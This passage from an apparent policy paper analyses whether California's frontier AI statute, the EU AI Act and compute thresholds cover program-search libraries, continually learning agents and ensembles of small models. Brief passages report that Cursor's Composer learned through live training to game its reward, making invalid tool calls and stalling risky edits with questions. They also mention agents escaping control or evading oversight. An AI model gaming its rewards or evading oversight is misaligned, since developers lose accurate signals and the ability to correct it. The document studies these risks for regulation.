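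Under the guidelines, however, systems that infer only "in a narrow manner" may fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. The excluded systems include those that improve or speed up well-established mathematical optimisation methods. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems* lists others, including basic data processing and classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good answers. A program that searches for a better circuit layout could therefore count both as a covered search method and as an excluded optimisation heuristic.

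Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) predicts that deciding whether a particular tool infers will be complex. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). California's definition also uses "infers" but has no recital or list of exclusions, so a rule engine probably meets the definition more easily there.

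For most hybrids this dispute makes no difference, because the network infers on any reading. It matters when there is no network left.

### A library built by search

Suppose a company trains a *guide network* on public code and technical manuals with 10^23 FLOP. The network proposes programs, and a search tests variations of them against formal specifications, using 10^26 integer operations before release. The search doesn't update any parameters, but it produces a library of millions of verified programs for tasks as different as scheduling trains and breaking into computer networks. Customers in California and Europe describe what they want, and the guide network selects and combines programs from the library.

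In California, the product meets the three foundation-model conditions fairly easily if the guide and library together count as one model. Integer operations count toward California's compute threshold. The product exceeds that threshold only if the search counts as training, in which case the total is 1.001 × 10^26 operations, a tenth of a percent over.

A prosecutor could point to the statute's compute rule, which ends with "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and argue that attaching a library that multiplies what the product can do is a material modification. The defence could answer that the examples before that phrase, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change parameters, and that the statute describes a weight as a number "adjusted through training", whereas the search adjusted no weights. The defence's argument is stronger,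 because the frontier-model definition depends on how a model "was trained" rather than how much computing went into the product.

Under the European test for general-purpose models, coverage depends on what the guide network can do. It generates code, which counts as text. Its compute, 10^23 FLOP, is at the Commission's threshold, so with the permitted 30% error its provider could honestly report a figure above or below it. Article 3 also requires the model to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Most of the network's guesses are wrong without the library, though the product that includes both is competent at many tasks. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues note in commentaries for Aspen Digital that the Commission never explained "competently". But the Commission does advise providers who contest a systemic-risk classification to describe the model's expected tool use, which suggests that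 abilities that depend on a tool may count.

The Commission's general rule is that all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. Recital 111 also refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". If the library is part of the model, a search run before release fits that description much better than it fits the word "trained". But the EU counts only floating-point operations, and the search used none, so it adds nothing to the total. If the company had run the same search in floating point, the general rule would have put the product at ten times the threshold.

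The compute-only formula clearly covered or excluded every earlier system, but it is unclear whether it covers this one, because it too applies to a model "trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 also defined an AI model as a component of an information system, which makes it harder to treat the guide and the library as one model.

| System | California formula | EU general-purpose | EU systemic-risk | Compute-only |
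|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 6 × 10^24 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Guide network with library, 10^23 + 10^26 | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered, unless general-purpose and either designated or as capable as the leaders | Probably not covered |
| Library alone | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

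AlphaProof meets the Commission's criterion, since Lean tactics are code, but it is still excluded because, like the speech transcription model, it does only one kind of task.

Leaving out the guide and its library would be a failure if the product could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack unsupervised. A company that wanted to avoid the law could try to keep them excluded by not fine-tuning on the library, since even one round would turn the search into a source of training data and strengthen the case for counting it. A search this large is still a remote prospect. At roughly 10^12 integer operations a second each, a million server processors would need about three years to finish it, though specialised chips could be much faster if the programs suited them.

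### When only code remains

Now suppose the company deletes the guide network and sells the library with a conventional menu for choosing programs. The product then has no weights. AlphaEvolve's customers already receive something like this on a small scale, because they deploy the improved program and not Gemini. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced in July that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve.

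Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone defined, but a machine wrote the rules in this library. The Commission also holds that inference can take place while developers are building a system, as well as in use. A routing program that AlphaEvolve found might therefore be an AI system, even though an identical program written by a human engineer would not be. Being an AI system would not make it a general-purpose AI *model*, however. The library has no parameters to update, so its compute is zero under the Commission's narrow count, and only the exception for unusually general models could bring it within that definition.

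California's conditions fit no better, because nobody trained the library on any data. Some of the duties would also not work as intended. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. A thief could copy the library and gain all its capabilities without accessing any weights, so the theft would not count as this kind of incident even if it led to someone's death.

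How much this omission matters depends on what the code can do. AlphaEvolve works on programs of up to hundreds of lines, each for one job. A collection of attack programs resembles the malware that criminal law already deals with. Omitting a program without weights that could take on unfamiliar tasks would be much more serious, but no published search has come close to producing one.

### Counting every heavy search

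A legislature could close the gap by counting all the computation that contributes to a product's abilities, whether or not anything was trained. Combined with the compute-only formula, that rule would cover a lot of harmless engineering. Chip designers run long searches for the best way to place and connect components, and forecasters run them to tune weather models. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three years. Google DeepMind's list of uses for AlphaEvolve includes chip-making simulations and power grids, where better solutions would not help anyone build a weapon.

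The California formula would be less likely to cover a chip-layout tool, because such a tool is not designed for generality. General-purpose optimisation software is a harder case. Companies use the same solver for timetables, investment portfolios and factory schedules, so it is adaptable by design, and it falls outside the definition mainly because nobody trained it on a broad data set. Amending the definition so that "trained" includes search would weaken that protection. Counting a search only when its results ship with a foundation model would avoid the problem, but would miss the library when it is sold alone.

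### The language model inside

Defenders of the current wording can reply that today's strongest hybrids contain a large language model, and that the law covers them through that model. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performed better as the underlying model improved. If that model is a frontier model, its developer already has duties. California's definition of catastrophic risk also supports this reply, because it excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

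The reply weakens as the guiding model gets smaller. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program search, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks and performed well for its cost with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published record on their simple test problem was to run a cheap model many times, but on a harder problem the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

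A neural network that guides a symbolic solver may also be too specialised to count as general. Chervonyi and colleagues got similar results from models trained in ordinary language and models trained only in AlphaGeometry's formal language. A network that writes only geometric constructions would not count as a general-purpose model.

In geometry, the neural network has turned out to be almost unnecessary. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) solved 21 of 30 olympiad problems with purely symbolic methods and very little computing. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) replaced the language model with hand-written rules for adding points and solved 28 of the same 30. The original AlphaGeometry solved 25, and adding points at random also solved 25. Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry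 2 and a rival system, TongGeometry, both solved all 30.

Geometry suits this approach unusually well, because a short list of rules settles most problems once the right points have been added to the diagram. Elsewhere, systems have been relying more on the language model. AlphaEvolve benefits from larger language models, which its predecessor FunSearch did not. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, which AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had missed by a point.

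## Would an agent that never stops learning be covered?

In *continual learning*, a network or its memory keeps changing after customers start using it, whereas a search like AlphaEvolve's can improve a product without changing the network. Frontier AI laws are mostly written for models that finish training before release. The developer can then add up the compute, compare the total with a threshold and publish a report on the finished model. An agent that never stops learning has no final total, and it may gain abilities after release that the report doesn't cover.

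### Three ways to keep learning

Most language models learn nothing lasting from their users. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. These models can use whatever is in the current conversation, but their parameters do not change after training ends.

A developer can get around this in three ways:

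- It can train the shared model on data from everyday use and give every customer the new version.
- It can have the agent save notes as text or files and read them before its next task. The parameters don't change.
- It can train a separate version for each user, so that one customer's data affects only that customer's copy.

Separate versions are practical because of *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the large model unchanged. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A typical adapter adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *AdapterSwap* (2024) uses such adapters to keep updating a model's knowledge and to control who can access which parts of it.

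At least one product on sale already updates its shared weights. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it is no worse than the old one. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

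### Learning without forgetting

The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material and then trains on it. As the model trained on successive passages, its performance on earlier ones gradually fell. The method is also slow, because judging each piece of training material means fine-tuning and testing the whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

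Behrouz and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing the network's design. Their model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds. Each block keeps its parameters fixed for a set number of tokens, adds up the corrections computed from those tokens, and applies them all at once. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, while slow blocks preserve older knowledge that the fast ones may lose.

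In one experiment, models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their input, and then translate both into English. An ordinary model did much worse than when it learned each language alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the two in sequence and did almost as well as the ordinary model had when learning them separately. These models are small, though. The largest that the team trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens. Its training took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

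Forgetting may also be avoidable without a new design. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to drift away from the pretraining data, and finds that mixing in text the model has generated greatly reduces it, as long as the model has enough spare capacity. Most of those experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar method on models of up to 4 billion parameters. A frozen copy of the old model wrote questions and answers, and the updated model, which trained on them alongside the new task, lost less of what it knew. The experiments also showed that a model's average score can hide the loss of particular abilities.

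*Test-time training* is a temporary kind of learning in which the model adjusts some of its parameters while it reads a document and discards the changes afterwards. The European Commission's narrow count includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so read literally it includes the compute for every such adjustment, even though none of them lasts. The compute thresholds also depend on a clear border between training and use, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that a model built to learn continually does not have one.

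### When does the count stop?

The AI Act's preamble, the European Commission's guidelines and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) have different implications for an agent that keeps learning after release.

| Provision | Wording | Effect on learning after release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Recital 111 | Compute includes activities to enhance the model "prior to deployment" | The count may stop at release |
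| Commission guidelines, on monitoring | Providers should monitor compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" | The count continues |
| Commission guidelines, on lifecycle | The provider's later work "forms part of the same model's lifecycle" | An updated model is not a new model |
| California, on compute | The total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | The count continues |
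| California, on reports | A report is due for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" | Some updates need a new report |

In the EU rules, the recital conflicts with the monitoring rule. The Commission holds that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run" and continues through its "development, market availability, and use". Monitoring compute during use would make little sense if the count had stopped at release.

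A provider could argue from the plain words of the recital that its total was fixed on the day the model launched. The Commission could reply that the recital says the total *includes* computation before deployment, which doesn't rule out counting more, and that Article 51 itself has no cut-off date. That reply is probably enough, but the Commission could also say that each updated version has its own deployment, so Cursor's training would always come before the deployment of some version. This second argument is weaker because it conflicts with the Commission's own view that all the versions are one model. It also fails for a network like Hope, whose parameters change while it is working.

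California's statute is clearer. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and doesn't mention release, so each of Composer's five-hour cycles would add to the total.

### Crossing a threshold during use

Suppose a company trains a general office agent with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in California and Europe. The copies learn together, and their shared updates add 10^22 FLOP a day, which takes only about 230 H100 chips at half their peak speed. At that rate, the agent crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 400 days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 26 years.

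| Compute added per day (FLOP) | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 400 days | 26 years |
| 10^23 | 40 days | 2.6 years |
| 10^24 | 4 days | 94 days |

A model that starts close to the California threshold would reach it sooner, and many leading models may start close to it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. A model released at 8 × 10^25 FLOP that adds 10^23 FLOP a day would become a frontier model 200 days after release.

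The date also depends on what the daily figure includes. The 10^22 in the example covers only the updates, but the agent learns from text it wrote while serving customers. The EU's cumulative count would include the compute used to generate that text, which is about a third of the compute used to train on it. If the agent trains on everything it writes, it crosses 10^25 after 300 days. If it writes a hundred tokens for every one it trains on, and the Commission counts them all, as it does discarded samples, the agent crosses in 12 days. The provider would reply, with good reason, that it produced the text for its customers, who needed it anyway, but the guidelines don't address data that comes from serving customers.

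The provider may have to notify the Commission well before the model meets the threshold, because notice is due within two weeks of learning that it *will*. A company that plans to use 10^22 FLOP a day can calculate before launch when the model will reach the threshold. The guidelines don't specify how far ahead a provider must forecast, but the heavier duties begin only when the model meets the threshold.

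### A separate copy for each user

Now suppose the agent has a million users and each user's copy learns alone. Together the copies still add 10^22 FLOP a day, but each adds only 10^16. If the Commission adds the copies together, the agent crosses 10^25 FLOP after 400 days, as before, but if it treats each copy separately, none crosses for about 1.1 million years.

The guidelines support either adding up the compute used to train every user's copy or counting each copy separately. All development by the provider belongs to one model's lifecycle, which suggests a single total. But the general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and one user's copy gains nothing from the training of another. Counting separately is more sensible, because a million slightly different assistants are not as capable as one assistant with all their training.

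The result changes if the company merges the copies. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a provider merges, so merging the copies after 500 days would produce a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could keep most of that compute out of the count by training the shared model on the copies' outputs instead, since the count excludes the training of parent models in distillation.

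It is also less clear who the developer is. The Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or someone else has modified a model, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the copies run on the company's servers, the company probably remains the provider of all of them. If a customer downloads the agent and it learns on the customer's own computer, the customer may be the one modifying it. But at 10^16 FLOP a day, the customer would need more than 500,000 years to pass the one-third threshold and become a provider. In California, the total includes compute for modifications that "the developer applies", so a company that wrote the learning software but never sees the results could argue that it applied nothing.

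Cursor raises a more immediate version of this question. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 are based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor is modifying another company's model. An update every five hours comes to about 1,750 a year. The one-third rule refers to the compute used for "the modification", and the guidelines don't say whether a series of small updates is one modification or many. Adding up the compute from all the updates is the only workable approach, because otherwise any firm could stay below the limit by training in instalments.

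### An agent with no starting point

Silver and Sutton's vision of agents that learn mainly from experience suggests a harder case. In this hypothetical, a company sells an agent that starts with a small, untrained network and learns everything from its work for customers, using 10^23 FLOP a day.

The Commission describes the large pre-training run as the "foundational training run" that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. This agent never has a separate run like that, so its provider could argue that neither the lifecycle nor the duties lasting "throughout" it have begun. The better view is that the agent's whole working life is the foundational run, since that is when it acquires its general capabilities. The Act itself doesn't require a separate pre-training stage.

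That view creates a practical problem, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the run starts. This run has no planned end, so the provider can estimate the rate of compute use but not the total.

The agent's legal status also changes as it learns. On its first day it can do nothing competently, so it isn't a general-purpose model under Article 3. At some point it becomes one, but no rule sets when the provider has to check. California's conditions depend on the developer's design, so they can apply from the start. The "original training run" continues as the agent learns and passes 10^26 operations after 1,000 days. A company that intends from the outset to use that much compute is a frontier developer as soon as training begins. It could still dispute whether experience is a "broad data set", as the developer of the general planner could.

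| System | California formula | EU general-purpose | EU systemic-risk | Compute-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent at release, 6 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless designated or as capable as the leaders | Not covered |
| Office agent after 401 days of shared learning | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered, by presumption | Not covered |
| Office agent after 401 days, separate copies | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
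| Office agent that learns only through notes | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless designated or as capable as the leaders | Not covered |
| Agent with no pre-training, after 1,001 days | Probably covered | Covered once competent | Covered by presumption, if general-purpose | Covered |

The method of learning matters a great deal, as the agent that learns through notes shows. Over a year, it might write and test instructions for breaking into hundreds of kinds of computer network. The company could copy those files to every customer overnight, and every customer's agent would gain the skill without any training operations. If the notes made a billion-dollar cyberattack possible, leaving the agent out of the definition would be a serious failure by California's standard. The Commission could designate the model, provided it was willing to treat what the agent can do with its notes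 as a capability of the model.

### More compute without more ability

A cumulative total can keep rising while an agent's abilities stay flat or decline. The office agent might spend its 400 days learning new versions of its customers' software and forgetting the old ones. SEAL's gradual losses show how easily such forgetting can happen. The agent would then cross the systemic-risk threshold without being any more dangerous than on the day of its release.

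The agent would also have fallen further behind its competitors by the time it crossed the threshold. Suppose the largest training run at the time of release is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year. The agent's compute falls from 1.2% of the leader's at release to about 0.3% when it crosses the threshold, yet the law presumes from then on that it matches the most advanced models.

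In Europe, the provider can contest the presumption with test results. If the agent is still learning, a successful challenge may not last, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. California has no procedure for contesting coverage, so a stagnant agent that passed 10^26 would stay a frontier model.

The compute-only formula would also eventually cover narrow systems that keep learning, just as it covers the chess-only planner. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with other methods. Such a system is far below any threshold today.

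An agent can also become more dangerous while its general ability stays the same. If it forgets its training to refuse harmful requests, it may help with a harmful task that it was always capable of. Learning from users can also produce new bad behavior. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. The problems were harmless, but a report published at launch could not have described them because they arose from live training.

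### When does an update need a new report?

Under California's statute, an updated frontier model needs a new transparency report if it has been "substantially modified", but the statute doesn't define that phrase. A large frontier developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. A smaller one doesn't need a framework, so it can decide without writing down a rule.

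Frequent updates make this discretion more important. A developer that compares each version with the one before it may never find a substantial change, even if the agent changes greatly over a year. Comparing each version with the last one the developer reported on would solve this, but the statute doesn't require it.

The word "deploying" is also hard to apply to such an agent. California defines it as making a model available to a third party. If a company sends out a new version every five hours, the first version above 10^26 operations is a new frontier model, and the company must publish a report when it releases that version. But if the agent crosses the threshold while learning on a customer's computer, the company has made nothing available that day and can plausibly say that no report is due.

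The European approach suits continual learning better, because many of its duties are ongoing. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle, and a provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing and reducing the risks. The Commission also expects more thorough checks before key decisions.

But treating every version as the same model gives agents released before 2 August 2025 an advantage over newer ones. Providers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to a model's entire lifecycle. An agent released in July 2025 could have had its weights updated several times a day since then and still benefit from the extension, while a competitor that began a new pre-training run and released an equally capable agent in September 2025 had to comply from the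 start.

### Plans for changes fixed in advance

Regulators of other products have already had to decide when a learning system must be reassessed. Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

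The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A plan for the office agent could specify which data it may learn from and how much compute the company may add each month. It could also require testing before each release to see whether the agent would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and set scores at which the company must stop the updates and publish a new report. Cursor already tests each version of Composer before release, but Jackson and colleagues describe those tests as a check that the model hasn't become worse at its job. A safety plan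 would also need to include tests for gains in dangerous abilities.

The comparison has limits. A device that reads heart scans has one purpose, so its manufacturer can say in advance what an improvement would look like. A general agent may learn skills that nobody anticipated, so its plan would need firm limits on dangerous abilities. The FDA also reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas no official approves a Californian safety framework. California could still easily borrow part of the idea by requiring large developers to include such a plan in the framework, where they already have to explain what counts as a substantial modification. But that would affect only models the law already covers, so an agent released at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would need no plan in California for its first 26 years.

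### Learning inside the company

A company can also let an agent learn from the company's staff for months before selling it. Developers do keep strong models to themselves. 机器之心 reports that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 show three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's index of general capability.

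In Europe, a developer could rely on the exemption for research and prototyping before a model reaches the market. The AI Act defines reaching the market as supplying a model for distribution or use, and a company doesn't supply a model to itself. But the European Commission also treats a model as having reached the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others, as with the robot firm's world model, or if it is used in internal processes that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union".

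Continual learning makes the research exemption harder to apply, because the same work is both use and training. Suppose an agent repairs the servers behind a company's public chatbot and learns from each repair. The company could call this development, but the chatbot depends on those repairs, so the Commission's test should cover the agent. An agent that only designs experiments for the company's next model is more likely to be exempt. Exempting it may be a mistake, since an agent with access to the company's research computers could do a great deal of damage if it escaped control.

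California deals with internal use more directly. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, and must provide for a review before extensive internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An agent that learned at Composer's pace would go through about 440 versions between summaries.

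These duties apply only to frontier models. The company doesn't have to send the state a summary about an internal agent, however capable it is, until learning from the staff takes the agent past 10^26 operations. The public transparency report isn't due until the company makes the agent available to someone outside the company.

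## Would an ensemble of small models be covered?

An *ensemble* spreads compute over several models that work together, none of which has to be large, whereas a continually learning agent keeps adding compute to a single model. The legal thresholds apply to each model separately, so whether an ensemble is covered depends on how many models there are.

### One model or several?

From the outside, a customer could not tell these four arrangements apart:

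- A *mixture of experts* is one model. Many of its layers contain several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small gate chooses a few of them for each token. The developer trains the gates and experts together, and no expert works on its own.
- *Merged weights* also make one model. The developer combines the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them number by number.
- Separate models joined by a *router*, which decides who answers each request, are several models. So are models that read and discuss each other's answers.
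- Many copies of one model are still one model. The law counts its training once, whether the company runs one copy or a million.

Merging models requires access to their weights and usually compatible designs, as Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains. A router only has to send requests and receive answers, so it can combine models from rival companies.

### How routers and mixtures of agents work

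Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Avengers*, describe a simple router for small open models:

1. Convert each question in a practice set into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists.
2. Sort the questions into 64 clusters.
3. Test every model on the practice questions and record its score in each cluster.
4. When a new question arrives, find the nearest cluster and pick the model that scored best there.
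5. Have that model answer ten times and return the most common answer.

Other routers are neural networks. Fugu, a product from Japan's Sakana AI, uses a small language model with an extra output that scores each available "worker" model. To train it, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on questions with known answers. If r is a worker's average score on a question, its target share is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over all workers, where τ controls how strongly the router favours the best one. With τ = 0.1, workers that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get shares of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. The router learns to predict these shares from the question alone, and it chooses a worker without writing any text.

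A *mixture of agents* combines answers instead of choosing between models. Several models answer the question, and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57.5%.

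### Can small models match a large one?

Ensembles of small models can sometimes match or beat large models on average scores. Zhang and colleagues' ensemble of ten models, each with about 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 on average across 15 datasets. Three well-chosen models were enough to match GPT-4.1.

In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to direct five specialists of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The ensemble averaged 70.1% on ten benchmarks that combine pictures and text, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 on seven benchmarks, including charts and geometry, but did much worse on advanced visual mathematics (43.4% compared with 61.5%). Six of the ten benchmarks came from the same datasets as the training questions, but the ensemble still led by about half a point on the other four. By then, GPT-5 was nine months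 old and OpenAI had released stronger models.

Routing can also save money. *LLMRouter* (2026) found that always calling the largest model cost the most and did worse than learned routers, because smaller models solved many of the questions the largest one failed. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on 33 models and 21 datasets. With a pool of leading models, the best routers beat GPT-5's average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did not beat GPT-5, and a commercial one from OpenRouter did 24.7% worse.

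Routing questions among small models works less well when the questions are hard. When three or fewer of the 20 small models tested could answer a question, the two routers that Li and colleagues examined got it right only about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues also left out datasets so difficult that all the small models did badly. Expert-level help with a weapon is more likely to resemble the questions they left out than the ones they kept.

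Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains why routers gain so little. A router or a vote can only return an answer that one of its models gave. If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, and routing can add at most (1 − β) minus the accuracy of the best single model. On one set of questions, fifteen models all got the same 3.3% wrong, and the best of them got 92.3% right, so a perfect router could have added 4.4 percentage points. Chen's first trained router achieved about 9% of that gain, and three stronger ones achieved none of it or reduced accuracy.

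Models also fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems.

A mixture of agents can exceed this limit because it writes a new answer. However, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often works better than mixing models, particularly when the models differ in quality. Coordination can also make models less successful. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), eleven models did tasks alone and then in coordination with others, and the weakest succeeded about half as often when coordinating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 arrangements with equal compute and found that adding agents tended to make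 the results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set.

The most impressive results come from ensembles of large models. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that Fugu beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning without using Fable 5 itself, but the models Fugu does use are other companies' leading ones. No published ensemble of small models has matched the current frontier across the full range of tasks, so the legal gap is more of a future problem than a present one.

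### The patchwork argument

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task people routinely do, might be a group of agents. The paper calls this the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis.

Their argument starts from the unevenness of today's agents, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Different tools and training give agents different strengths. Using the most capable model for every task is expensive, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and need software to direct them. Shared protocols let agents from different companies find each other and pass on work. For example, four agents could write a financial report that none of them could produce alone, with one finding company filings, another extracting the figures, a third analysing them, and a fourth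 coordinating the work and writing the summary.

With enough skills in the network, the group could become generally capable, either gradually or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks across a wide range of subjects that no member can solve alone.

The evidence on coordination costs counts against the hypothesis, at least for weak agents. The paper's argument also rests partly on a limitation of most models at the time, which could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Single models now handle much longer tasks, so there is less need for a group. The economic argument has held up better, since routing can still be cheaper than using one large model for everything.

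Patchwork AGI, a network that forms as agents from many companies start to trade with each other, would be very hard to fit into the frontier AI laws. Those laws place duties on whoever trained or supplied a model, but nobody trains such a network. An ensemble that a single company builds on purpose is an easier case because there is a company to regulate.

### Fifty specialists and a router

Suppose a company trains 50 language models from scratch, each with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a 45-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. It trains each model on general web text and then mainly on one field, such as contract law, virology or network security. Each model can hold a conversation and handle ordinary writing, but it does expert work only in its own field. A small router sends each request to one model or divides a longer job among several. The company sells the ensemble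 as one product in California and Europe.

The 50 training runs total 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold and 20 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. No single specialist reaches half of the EU threshold.

| System | California formula | EU general-purpose | EU systemic-risk | Compute-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist, 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless designated or as capable as the leaders | Not covered |
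| 50 specialists and router, 2 × 10^26 in total | Unclear | Each specialist covered; unclear as a whole | Probably not covered as a whole | Probably not covered |
| The same specialists merged, 2 × 10^26 | Probably covered | Covered | Covered, by presumption | Probably covered |

In California, a prosecutor could argue that the ensemble is one model, because the statute defines an AI model as a "system". The argument is stronger here than for the library of programs that a search produced, because the company trained every specialist. If the ensemble counts as one model, its data is broad, its purpose is general, and its compute is over the threshold.

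The company could answer that the statute refers to "the original training run", whereas its product had 50. The statute also mentions harm from a frontier model combined with other software, which implies that the model is only part of the combination. And if any group of cooperating models counted as one model, it would be hard to say where a model ends. The company has the stronger argument, but the word "system" leaves some doubt.

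The company would have some trouble arguing in court that its ensemble is 50 separate models if it had marketed the ensemble as one. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announcement, for example, describes the product as "a full multi-agent orchestration system as a single foundation model". Such a description would not settle the question, though, because it does not change how the parts were trained.

Under EU law, each specialist is a general-purpose model if it can competently do a range of ordinary language tasks. If all 50 can, the company must give its customers documentation for each one, but that documentation may not describe what the models can do together. The European Commission reads "model" broadly so that successive versions count as one model, but 50 separate pre-training runs suggest 50 models. The Commission could try to designate one specialist as a systemic-risk model and treat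 the other 49 as its tools. That would be hard to justify, because the specialist alone does not come close to the leading models.

The compute-only formula is no better at covering an ensemble, because Executive Order 14110 treated a model as a component of a larger system. That description fits a single specialist model much better than the whole ensemble.

### The same product after a merge

Suppose the company copies the 50 sets of parameters into one large network and uses the router as its gate. It then trains this network briefly so that the parts work together. Requests still go to the same blocks of parameters, and nearly all the answers are the same as before.

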